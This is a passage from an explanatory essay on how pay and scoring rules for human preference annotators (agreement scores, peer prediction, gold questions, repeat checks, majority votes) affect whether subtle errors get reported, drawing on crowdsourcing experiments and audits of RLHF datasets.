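The misleading hint pulled the average away from the truth under flat pay. The matching bonus didn't make this worse and may have helped, although the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Workers evidently didn't all answer 60, although output agreement would have let them collect the bonus that way without counting anything. They had a picture in front of them, couldn't see one another's answers and had little chance to learn what other people did.

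The Peer Truth Serum cut the error by 85% compared with flat pay, a statistically significant result. It lowers the threshold of one half by paying more for a match on an unexpected answer. In preference labeling, a vendor could pay extra when two annotators both reject the tidier response. If that match paid six times as much, an annotator would expect to earn more by reporting an error whenever *q* was above one-seventh. But the researchers knew which way their workers would lean because they had planted the hint themselves. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca later developed and tested a more general version in *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum* (2016).

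Faltings and colleagues also tested the Bayesian Truth Serum, a rule that asks people to predict others' answers as well as give their own, and their result fits poorly with Shaw, Horton and Chen's. They explained the rule in wording taken from the earlier experiment. It gave the worst results both with no hint, where the average was off by 7.23, and with the hint of 60, where it was off by 11.74. Under this rule, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the simpler rules. Asking people to think about their peers may help when they are judging a website and only confuse them when they are counting phones.

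### The experiment where it failed

Also in 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Trick or Treat*. They turned a peer prediction rule into a Halloween game on Mechanical Turk. A group of children visits one of two houses, chosen at random. House A gives out M&M's 20% of the time and house B 70% of the time; otherwise they give out gummy bears. Each player secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player according to what everyone claimed. The same three or four players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of what the others had claimed. They earned $1 for taking part plus their average reward per round.

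One version was plain output agreement between three players. A player received $1.50 for matching a randomly chosen partner's claim and 10 cents otherwise. Honesty was an equilibrium because the partner of a player who got M&M's had a 59% chance of having them too, and the partner of a player who got gummy bears had a 66% chance. Honest players would have averaged 98 cents a round, while players who all made the same claim every time would have earned $1.50.

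By the end, players in 36% of these games had settled on all claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common candy, and players in fewer than 4% had settled on honesty. In another version, matching on M&M's paid the most, and the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%.

The researchers then changed the rule to discourage unanimous claims. In one version with four players, unanimous claims were no longer an equilibrium. In another, unanimous claims paid only 15 cents, compared with an average of 50 cents for honesty. Players largely stopped making unanimous claims, but they did not settle on honesty in any game of either version. By contrast, two-thirds of people who played alone for a flat 90 cents a round told the truth throughout.

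The flat-pay result comes from a game in which telling the truth took no work, since players only had to name the candy on the screen. The researchers suggest that honesty was the easiest choice under flat pay, and that peer prediction may do better where careful work takes much more effort than strategic behavior. In preference labeling the easy choice is to skim, so flat pay wouldn't necessarily produce careful labels.

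Faltings and colleagues object that the experiment tested a game rather than real work, and that ordinary crowd work doesn't involve repeated rounds with the same partners. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either candy, whereas workers on some projects might lose their accounts for a false label.

Like the people counting phones, commercial annotators do effortful work and usually can't see what others have chosen. But they also repeat similar tasks and get feedback, as the Halloween players did. An annotator who receives corrections and scores for months can learn which labels pass, even without talking to anyone. Pay for agreement seems to improve work when the obvious way to match is to do the task properly, and to fail once people learn an easier way. None of these experiments tested what people do after finding an error that they expect others to miss, which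 is the decision that matters most here.

### Consensus meetings

Some annotators can also reach agreement by talking to each other. A rater who worked on Google's products through the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian that raters who had disagreed were supposed to settle on an answer in consensus meetings. In practice, the rater said, the more domineering person prevailed.

A meeting should be good for catching subtle errors, because the annotator who looked up the 2008 final can show the other person the match record. Under output agreement, that annotator has to guess whether anyone else looked it up. But reviewing evidence takes time, and another rater told the Guardian that managers had pushed her to work faster while she was editing material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. When nobody has time to look at the evidence, confidence and stubbornness have more influence on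 the outcome.

GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism, so a piece rate can't explain what happened in these meetings, and a vendor that switched to hourly pay could still have the problem. The account comes from one person, so it can't show how often raters gave way to someone who was wrong. If a vendor keeps only the final ratings, the developer can't find out either, because the records will show only that the two raters agreed.

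How Google uses the ratings is also unclear. The company told the Guardian that it uses them to check its systems' performance, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a bad rating would lead Google to misjudge a system, but Google would not train the system on that rating. The ratings could still have an indirect effect if engineers use them to decide what to change.

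### When agreement is what the developer wants

Agreement scores are good at catching people who aren't doing the work. Someone who clicks at random between two answers will match another annotator half the time. Over 100 comparisons, that person has less than a 1 in 500 chance of reaching 65% agreement. Without some check like this, a vendor paying by the task would attract people who click through as fast as they can, and their labels would be worse than those of honest annotators who sometimes choose the answer they expect others to choose.

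In some projects, annotators are also supposed to conform. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, they apply the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 project this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it made sense to drop annotators who often disagreed with them. An annotator in this role who ignores the guidelines because they like long answers is doing the job badly.

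In the second role, annotators supply evidence about facts or about what people think. In the third, they represent the public and so have authority to decide how the model should behave. The table lists Coyne's examples and the likely effect of rewarding agreement in each case.

| Role | Example | Effect of rewarding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | Helps, if the other annotators understand what the developer wants |
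| Evidence about facts | Whether advice on a medication dose is correct | Catches careless mistakes but discourages reports of errors that most people miss |
| Evidence about opinions | Whether repeating offensive words from popular songs is offensive | Makes minority views look rarer than they are |
| Authority | Whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer | Suppresses disagreement that annotators were there to express |

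Coyne considers agreement a suitable check for the first two rows but not for the last two. He reasons that when people agree on a fact, they are probably converging on something real. That holds if they reached their answers separately. Five annotators who each looked up the final and wrote "Germany" provide strong evidence, but five who chose the table because they expected the others to choose it provide hardly more than one would. A vendor can therefore learn more from agreement by measuring it quietly than by paying for it.

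Anthropic's researchers took a different approach from OpenAI's in 2022. They let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Coyne counts this as using annotators for evidence. It protects dissent better than a 75% agreement threshold does, but it protects less against annotators who don't bother to check.

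A single preference comparison can involve more than one of these roles. The developer's guidelines determine whether a table is better than a sentence, while the identity of the 2008 opponent is a matter of fact, and the annotator has to combine the two in one choice. Coyne recommends handling each part of such a judgment separately, though he accepts that this requires more computation. A vendor that did so could score annotators by agreement on layout and still give full credit to the only person who wrote "Germany".

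## What happens to errors that most annotators miss

Annotators paid by the piece lose money when they spend time looking for errors. If they are also scored on agreement, reporting an error that most others missed may lower their standing. A vendor that uses both rules could end up removing the annotators who catch these errors.

### Both rules in one example

The numbers in this example are invented. A vendor pays $6 for a comparison if the annotator's label matches the reviewer's, and nothing if it doesn't. A quick annotator finishes ten comparisons an hour without checking facts, while a careful one checks everything and finishes three. One comparison in ten contains a subtle error that changes the right choice. The careful annotator always catches it, the quick one never does, and the reviewer catches it 30% of the time. On the other comparisons, each annotator matches the reviewer 90%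 of the time.

quick annotator's score = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

careful annotator's score = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

The quick annotator earns $52.80 an hour (10 × $6 × 0.88) and the careful one earns $15.12 (3 × $6 × 0.84). If the vendor removes anyone who scores below 85%, it loses the careful annotator, the only one who finds the errors.

The table adds two variations. In the first, the reviewer always catches the error. In the second, the reviewer is no better at spotting the error than before but reads the careful annotator's written reason, which is persuasive 90% of the time.

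| | Reviewer catches 30% | Reviewer catches all | Written reason persuades 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick annotator's score | 88% | 81% | 88% |
| Careful annotator's score | 84% | 91% | 90% |
| Quick annotator's hourly pay | $52.80 | $48.60 | $52.80 |
| Careful annotator's hourly pay | $15.12 | $16.38 | $16.20 |
| Who falls below 85% | Careful | Quick | Neither |

Quick work pays about three times as much in every column. Even with a perfect reviewer, rejections cost the quick annotator only $4.20 an hour, so the cutoff is the only real deterrent to skipping checks. The careful annotator passes the cutoff if the reviewer catches at least 40% of the errors, and the quick annotator fails it if the reviewer catches more than 60%.

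This result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If checking also raised the careful annotator's match rate on ordinary comparisons from 90% to 92%, their score would be 85.8% and they would keep the job. Chance also matters, because the vendor reviews only a sample of each person's work. At the original 90% rate, the careful annotator has about a 54% chance of scoring below 85% after 100 reviewed comparisons, and the quick one has about a 14% chance. Many of the mismatches on ordinary comparisons may not be mistakes, since people can legitimately prefer different answers, as Liu and colleagues point out.

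How the reviewer handles disagreements also affects the quality of the developer's dataset. If the reviewer overrules every label they disagree with, the right choice goes into the dataset for 30% of the comparisons with errors, whichever annotator did them, so the careful annotator's extra 14 minutes per comparison don't improve the dataset. If the reviewer reads the annotators' reasons, the right choice goes in for 90% of the careful annotator's comparisons with errors.

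Some projects have given annotators more opportunity to explain their judgments than a single written reason allows. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an OpenAI project in which a second annotator often commented in detail on the first one's work, and the first could respond.

### Majority votes on hard comparisons

A vote among annotators can do worse than one annotator working alone. Suppose each of three annotators independently catches an error 30% of the time. At least two must catch it for the majority to be right:

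3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

With five annotators, the share of errors that the majority catches drops to 16.3%. With three, at least one annotator catches the error 66% of the time, so the vendor often collects the right answer but the other annotators outvote it.

An annotator who catches the error agrees with the majority only if at least one of the other two also catches it, which happens 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). An annotator who misses it agrees 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). If one comparison in ten contains such an error, catching them all lowers an annotator's agreement score by four points compared with missing them all, the same reduction that the inattentive reviewer caused.

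Voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on the comparisons with errors, so a developer who looks only at the total will conclude that voting works. Suppose that each annotator is right 80% of the time on the nine in ten comparisons without these errors. Voting then raises accuracy across the whole batch from 75% to about 83%, but lowers it from 30% to 21.6% on the comparisons with errors.

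Voting helped on average in an OpenAI project described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time. The paper doesn't break this gain down by difficulty.

*CleanPatrick* (2025) separates easy problems from hard ones, though in image data. Crowd workers with medical knowledge looked for faults in images, and experienced dermatologists checked some of the same ones. The two groups agreed 96% of the time on whether an image was off-topic or a near-duplicate, but only 67% of the time on whether it had the wrong label. The dermatologists also disagreed with one another about wrong labels, so the crowd wasn't necessarily wrong in the remaining third.

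### Two OpenAI summarization projects

OpenAI trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles by having annotators pick the best of four summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Annotators still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons. They even preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human summary, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news.

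The researchers concluded that the annotators had been judging something other than what the researchers meant by quality. They noted that annotators can work quickly if they mainly check whether a summary copies the text, which is very easy to do. This fits the idea that people take shortcuts under time pressure.

The instructions are an equally good explanation. Annotators had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model's were accurate 26 times for Reddit posts and 29 times for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The annotators who chose copies were therefore following their instructions and picking the more accurate summary, so their choices are poor evidence that hurried people overlook factual errors.

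*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) offers some evidence that annotators can share a standard the developer doesn't want. On its Reddit task, two annotators picked the same summary 46% of the time, compared with 38% for an annotator and a researcher, 61% for two researchers, and 25% expected by chance. The estimates are rough, and on another task annotators agreed more with researchers than with each other. The paper suggests having more researchers rate the same summaries, to rule out the possibility that one researcher's choices were unusual.

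Scale AI ran the quality control. It made gold questions from items on which several trusted annotators agreed, and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted annotators liked copying, freelancers who shared that preference would have done better on these questions. The paper doesn't examine that possibility and instead cites the speed of the process as the cause. Labels went straight into training, so some of a poor annotator's work was used before Scale AI could detect the problem.

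For the 2020 project, OpenAI instead paid annotators by the hour, collected labels in batches, gave annotators paid training and regular feedback, and discussed disagreements with them in a chat room and on video calls. Annotators now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The two projects' percentages aren't directly comparable because the later annotators chose between two summaries instead of four. Subtracting chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, puts them on roughly the same scale.

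| | 2019, Reddit task | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The annotators went from about a third of the researchers' own level of agreement to slightly above it. Hourly pay may have helped, but so might any of the other changes. OpenAI also kept agreement scoring, retaining only annotators who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and firing the lowest performers. The mismatch shrank even with this form of agreement-based quality control, though here the people setting the standard knew what they wanted and explained it.

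In a 2020 study, leaving out the labels of annotators with poorer agreement didn't make the reward model more accurate, which counts against strict cutoffs. But accuracy was measured against other human labels, so this result can't show whether those annotators had been catching errors that others missed.

### Faults in answers rated flawless

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on mistakes in other models' answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran it on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second annotator gave a similarly poor rating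 to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

The 24% covers only the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, not all of them. If it reported problems in half of the "flawless" answers, the reviewers confirmed serious faults in 12% of the total. Some of the problems CriticGPT reports don't exist, and its reports may have led a few reviewers to see faults that weren't there.

The 6% figure is at least as important for quality control, because a second person who gets no hint about where to look seldom finds a serious fault in an answer that the first person approved. A vendor that relied on second opinions would have seen little wrong with this data. The difference between 6% and 24% is also the closest real evidence on whether a written reason persuades a reviewer, although part of the gap must exist because CriticGPT singled out the more suspicious answers.

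Another test suggests that people can miss faults even when they have relevant experience and time to check. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then asked other contractors to review it. The reviewers came from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per review, but they still caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did.

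McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to three causes, in order of importance: people wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. Only the first might have to do with pay, since someone who stops after two comments may have decided that two were enough to get paid. But the paper doesn't state how OpenAI paid the reviewers, and a 50-minute review is not rushed.

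In a harder test, contractors had up to 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair written for a programming contest, without running any code. They did worse as the problems got harder, and critiques did not help significantly. Better incentives are unlikely to help when neither the person nor the AI assistant can find the fault.

OpenAI's quality control for rating the critiques was lighter than in the invented example. Contractors explained their ratings in writing, and a more experienced person reviewed a random sample of each contractor's tasks, with a median of 14%. At that rate, the careful annotator in the example would work about 240 hours before anyone had reviewed 100 of their comparisons.

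### Audits of preference data

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searched two public datasets for bad labels. One was HelpSteer2, the earlier NVIDIA dataset, in which Scale AI's annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The other was the preference data Anthropic released in 2022.

Their method for HelpSteer2 works in three steps:

1. Show a language model one labeled example and measure whether it gets better or worse at predicting similar ones. An example that makes its predictions much worse is suspect.
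2. Pair each suspect answer that has the top rating with a similar answer that has a low one.
3. Ask a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether the two answers share the same flaw despite their opposite ratings.

HelpSteer2 has 8,433 answers with the top rating. The first two steps produced 70 suspect pairs, and Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of them, compared with 4 of 70 in a random sample of other pairs. Some top-rated answers had invented citations or wrong dates, subtle errors like "Italy, 2008". The audit can't show how common these errors are, because it finds a faulty answer only if someone gave a similar one a low rating.

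Song and colleagues think it plausible that annotators favor fluent, well-formatted falsehoods, but they didn't test this. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that annotators often prefer fluent or confident answers even when wrong. It proposes labeling answers separately for factual accuracy and reversing preference pairs that are in the wrong order. That would correct the football comparison if the person who labeled accuracy had looked up the final.

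In Anthropic's data, Gemini judged the label wrong in 14.9% of a random sample of 1,490 comparisons, and in 32.4% of those the method had flagged. Many of these weren't factual errors. Some annotators had preferred an unhelpful evasion, and others had chosen harmful instructions over a safe refusal.

The number of labels found to be wrong depends heavily on which model judges them. In a held-out test set of Anthropic's comparisons, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When Song and colleagues gave the same cases to two other models, all three agreed that the label was wrong in only 38. Correcting the training labels raised a model's accuracy on the test comparisons only slightly, from 68.45% to 68.96%, with one full training run on each version of the data.

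Agreement scores probably didn't cause the faults in Anthropic's data, because its researchers didn't use them to filter workers. Such a filter might have removed some careless workers. The audit has no record for either dataset of how long annotators spent on an answer or how their pay was calculated, so it can't show whether haste caused the faults.

Expertise is another possible cause. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd workers' label still differed from the experts' in 23.6% of these comparisons, and the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2%.

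Two experts who judged the same comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, so Jha's figures don't show that the experts were right. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap between the groups well, because the gap was about as wide when the two answers came from models of very different quality as when the models were closely matched. Besides expertise, the groups may have differed in recruitment, training and pay.

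The need for expertise is clearest in technical work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relied on language models for math and coding comparisons because human annotators may not know every kind of problem well enough to judge it. Higher pay won't help an annotator find a mistake in a proof they can't follow.

AI judges have biases, which limit what an AI audit can establish. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all of them agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. These models were smaller than the ones Song and colleagues used, but if larger models have the same bias, an AI audit will miss some of the errors that the crowd missed.

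### The inconsistency study

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

The underlying data comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 chatbot prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, such as a request to explain how a security researcher takes apart an app to find weaknesses, and told raters to use their own values and judgment. Such ratings can't be checked against a reference, so the study isn't about missed errors in this sense. It also didn't test piece rates, since everyone rated the same 150 prompts and no one could rate more by working faster.

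"Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same prompt twice. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings)

Measuring inconsistency this way can penalize careful reading. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt 90 and every money prompt 10 has an inconsistency of zero. An annotator who reads each prompt and distinguishes a worried parent's question from a dangerous request will have ratings that vary widely within the theme, and an inconsistency close to one. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe prompts, so some of the "inconsistent" annotators may have been the more discerning ones. This might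 also help explain why the consistent half's harm ratings were 13 points higher on average.

The 18.6% is hard to reproduce from the details in the study. In the simulation behind it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine the two. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed about one verdict in nine rather than nearly one in five.

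A second dataset in the study did include true repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave quite different scores to an identical exchange. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real preference and only 4 to confusion about the task, such as failing to notice that the chatbot had repeated the prompt.

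They considered whether low effort might explain the inconsistencies, and answered that these persist among people who pass attention checks. But a person rushing through the task could also rate a greeting 10, 50 and 100, so scores alone can't show whether someone had no opinion or was in a hurry.

Teams that filter doubtful labels often have to choose between discarding every label for a comparison and discarding every label from an annotator. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had both options, among others. In the invented example, discarding by annotator would remove all of the careful annotator's work, including labels that nobody disputed.

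### Separating incentives from other causes

None of these studies varied annotators' pay or scoring while holding everything else fixed. They show that faulty labels get through, but the reasons remain largely unresolved.

Reviewing individual disagreements can help narrow down the reasons. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) sorted by cause 48 of the initial disagreements between two annotators, who had judged whether a fact-checking note written for one social media post also applied to another. Thirteen came from careless reading, such as overlooking a keyword. Fourteen were about whether a post made a factual claim or expressed an opinion, and the other 21 came from ambiguity or differences in interpretation and background knowledge. If preference labeling is similar, rushing could account for at most about a quarter of disagreements. This method can't count errors that both annotators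 miss, though, because those produce no disagreement.

A vendor can test whether its guidelines contribute to unreported errors by changing them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a collection of comparisons for testing reward models, reports from several pilots that telling annotators to look for major errors and omissions helped. If a vendor adds that instruction without changing the pay or cutoff, and annotators start reporting errors they used to pass over, the old guidelines were at least partly responsible.

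The same person may also judge differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference data for shifts caused by the rater's state and working conditions. These causes overlap with incentives. A tired annotator makes mistakes under any pay rule, but a piece rate may be why they kept working while tired.

A randomized experiment could separate the effect of incentives from other causes. A vendor would give all its annotators the same comparisons and guidelines, pay a random half by the task and the other half by the hour, and count how many known errors each group reports. The vendor could pay people to insert those errors, as McAleese and colleagues did. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors reported would take roughly 720 judgments of comparisons with errors. If one comparison in ten had an error, the experiment would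 need 7,200 comparisons. At $6 each, they would cost about $43,000, less than a tenth of the $500,000 that Lambert gives as a typical contract. The true cost would be somewhat higher, because judgments by the same person aren't independent.

If the vendor also randomly assigned half of each group to an agreement cutoff, the same 7,200 comparisons would test both rules. Testing whether the rules do more harm together than separately would take about four times as many comparisons.

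## Other ways to score and reward annotators

A vendor could change its rules without waiting for such an experiment. It could pay annotators for matching an expert, plant errors for them to find, test whether they give the same answer when shown the same comparison again, or use a more elaborate payment formula. These rules differ mainly in whether they reward an annotator who looks up the 2008 final and chooses Response 2 more than one who skims.

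### Random checks by a trusted evaluator

A trusted evaluator, such as a senior expert, can judge a random sample of each annotator's comparisons. Under the rule that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend, the vendor rewards annotators for matching the evaluator on the sampled comparisons and pays a fixed sum for the rest. It never compares annotators with one another. Annotators don't know in advance which comparisons the evaluator will see, so careful work pays if the sample is large enough:

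minimum share checked = (cost of careful work) / (extra reward for careful work on a checked comparison)

Suppose an annotator who earns $30 an hour takes six minutes to check the facts in a comparison, which is $3 of their time. One comparison in ten contains a subtle error that misleads everyone who skims, and the evaluator always catches it. Checking the facts then raises the annotator's rate of matching the evaluator by 10 percentage points. If a match pays $60, checking earns an average of $6 more on each comparison the vendor evaluates, so the vendor has to evaluate half of all comparisons to cover the $3. If a match pays $300, it has to evaluate a tenth.

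Above that share, careful work is an annotator's best choice whatever the others do, so annotators can't profit by all picking the longer answer.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that, under one condition, a vendor needs at least as many checks if it pays for unchecked comparisons by peer prediction as it does if it pays a fixed sum for them. The condition is that, even with no checks and no effort needed for careful work, annotators could be better off all reporting something easy to judge, such as which answer is longer, than all being honest. Under fairly mild assumptions, every general peer prediction rule they knew of met this condition. Peer prediction rewards people for staying with the group, so the checks have to outweigh that reward, whereas with a fixed sum they only have to outweigh one person's effort.

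The proof includes the number of checks but not the cost of the rewards. The simple rule had worked well for three years in a large class where students graded one another, but those students were rewarded with marks, while a vendor would have to pay the $60 or $300.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They let annotators choose any level of effort and pay them according to their rank. Earlier work by two of them had found that, in this setup, peer prediction could detect changes in effort about as well as random checks on 20% of tasks, provided people were already working fairly hard. But their model assumes that annotators honestly report whatever they notice, so it leaves out annotators who see an error and don't report it. Xu and colleagues also point out that a vendor would need very few checks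 if it punished bad work harshly enough, but pay usually can't go below zero.

The results change if the evaluator also misses the error. The table uses the same example, with half of all comparisons checked, and assumes that an evaluator who misses the error chooses the faulty answer.

| Share of errors the evaluator catches | Change in match rate from checking facts | Payment per match needed |
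|---|---|---|
| 100% | +10 points | $60 |
| 80% | +6 points | $100 |
| 60% | +2 points | $300 |
| 50% | None | No payment is enough |
| 30% | −4 points | Checking lowers pay |

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown allow for evaluators who make random mistakes but not for biased ones. If an evaluator shares the annotators' bias toward tidy tables, paying annotators to match that evaluator has the same effect as paying them to match the majority.

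Their proof also assumes that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what annotators report, an assumption they suggest changing in future work. A vendor could send the evaluator every comparison on which annotators disagree, but this could get expensive. If five annotators each give the usual answer to ordinary comparisons 80% of the time, they would be unanimous on only a third of them, and the evaluator would have to judge the rest.

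### Gold questions that contain subtle errors

With gold questions, the vendor pays for the trusted judgment once and reuses it for every annotator. The vendor can also choose what to test. In the example above, nine checks in ten go to comparisons without an error, where checking facts makes no difference. If the vendor instead made one comparison in ten a gold question with a subtle error, it could cover the cost of careful work by paying annotators $30 for each planted error they find.

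Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested whether gold questions work better when they look like ordinary ones. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. The gold questions looked like the others for 45 people, while for the rest the same two prompts ended with an instruction to choose a particular response. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both gold questions right.

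The researchers then measured accuracy on the seven ordinary comparisons.

| Type of gold question | Passed both | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Recognizable | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Disguised questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better than recognizable questions did, which makes sense because people can pass a recognizable question without judging anything. But this advantage was less than a third of a comparison out of the seven each person made, and with 45 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. Everyone had gold questions and could earn the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

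The researchers ran a reward model over the data and chose as gold questions the two comparisons where it assigned the highest probability to one answer, over 99.99%, so these questions didn't test for subtle errors either. They had good reason to choose clear-cut questions, because a wrong answer reveals little about effort when careful people would split evenly. But an annotator who skims will usually get an obvious question right and earn the same bonus as one who checks every fact.

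Choosing gold questions by a reward model's certainty could penalize careful annotators. A reward model trained on labels that favor tidy tables may rate a table as the better response with high confidence, even if the table contains an error. If the vendor uses that rating as the gold answer, an annotator who looks up the 2008 final and rejects the table for getting it wrong will fail the question. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the model's choices, which would help if the experts look up facts.

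A safer method is to insert an error into a correct answer, as McAleese and colleagues did with code. The vendor then knows that the question has a right answer and that it is hard to find. Checking everything in 100 comparisons takes an extra ten hours, worth $300 at $30 an hour. If ten of the comparisons contain planted errors, the vendor can cover this by paying $30 for each error found. The vendor could also rely on the threat of removal. For an annotator with $3,000 of future work at stake, checking is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of removal by at least 10 percentage points.

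A small set of planted errors is risky because people can learn to recognize them and check only those. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

Factual gold questions can also go out of date. In an example from Appen, every annotator answered that a tweet had 11 likes, but the answer key had a different number, probably because the tweet had gained likes since someone wrote the question. Appen advises the customer to look at the tweet before accepting the annotators' answer.

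### Asking annotators the same question twice

In a self-consistency check, the vendor shows an annotator the same comparison twice, some time apart, and counts how often the two answers match. It needs no expert and no answer key. Liu and colleagues, who propose it in *How Humans Help LLMs*, build on their coin-toss model of carelessness. Let *e* be the share of comparisons that an annotator treats carefully instead of tossing a coin. Even careful people sometimes change their minds, so let *g* be the share of careful comparisons where the second answer is no better than a guess. Then

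chance of the same answer twice = ½ + ½ × *e* × (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 10%, a fully careful annotator matches their earlier answers 95% of the time, one who is careful half the time matches 72.5%, and one who always tosses a coin matches 50%.

Repeats have the greatest advantage over expert checks when reasonable people disagree. Suppose careful annotators prefer the better answer 80% of the time and an expert prefers it 90% of the time. A careful annotator will then match the expert in only 74% of comparisons, and a coin-tosser will match in 50%. The careful annotator gives the same answer on 95% of repeats, which is further from the coin-tosser's 50%. The vendor therefore needs about three and a half times as many expert checks as repeats to tell the two annotators apart equally well.

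Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four public preference datasets, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator to keep misjudgments of annotator quality reasonably rare. They remark that a company able to afford that many expert judgments could hire the experts to do the labeling instead. The fourth dataset needed far fewer comparisons because its answers differed more clearly.

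The vendor has to know *g*, which depends on the task. In the small repeat test described earlier, people gave the same answer only 68% of the time. A vendor that assumed a *g* of 10% would conclude that these people had chosen at random on 60% of comparisons, though many of them may have had weak preferences.

The larger problem is that rewarding annotators for matching their own earlier choices can reward careless work. An annotator who always picks the longer answer takes a few seconds per comparison and matches their earlier choices 100% of the time, compared with 95% for a careful annotator. Worse, an annotator who skims the first time and checks the facts the second time loses a match because they caught their error.

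Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about people who read the instructions differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be very consistent, even if the developer meant something else. They recommend studying how annotators interpret the criteria to find such cases, and varying the wording of repeated items and the order of the options. Reversing the order would expose someone who always picks Response 1, but not someone who always picks the longer answer.

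A vendor could extend this idea by showing the same comparison twice with the formats swapped. The first time, the table has Italy as the 2008 opponent and the plain sentence has Germany. The second time, the two are switched. An annotator who checks will choose Germany both times, while one who just likes tables will choose Italy and then Germany. The vendor could detect this inconsistency without knowing who played in the final. The answers would have to be rewritten, but a language model could probably do most of that.

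### One bonus or pay in proportion

After measuring quality, the vendor must decide how to pay for it. It could pay a single bonus to anyone whose score reaches a pass mark, or make pay rise in proportion to the score. Liu and colleagues compared the two in a model where annotators dislike both effort and risk. They asked how quickly the company's profit under each rule approaches the profit it would make if it could see quality directly, as the number of measured comparisons, *n*, grows.

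- With a single bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*).
- With pay in proportion to measured quality, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and no other payment rule can improve on that rate.

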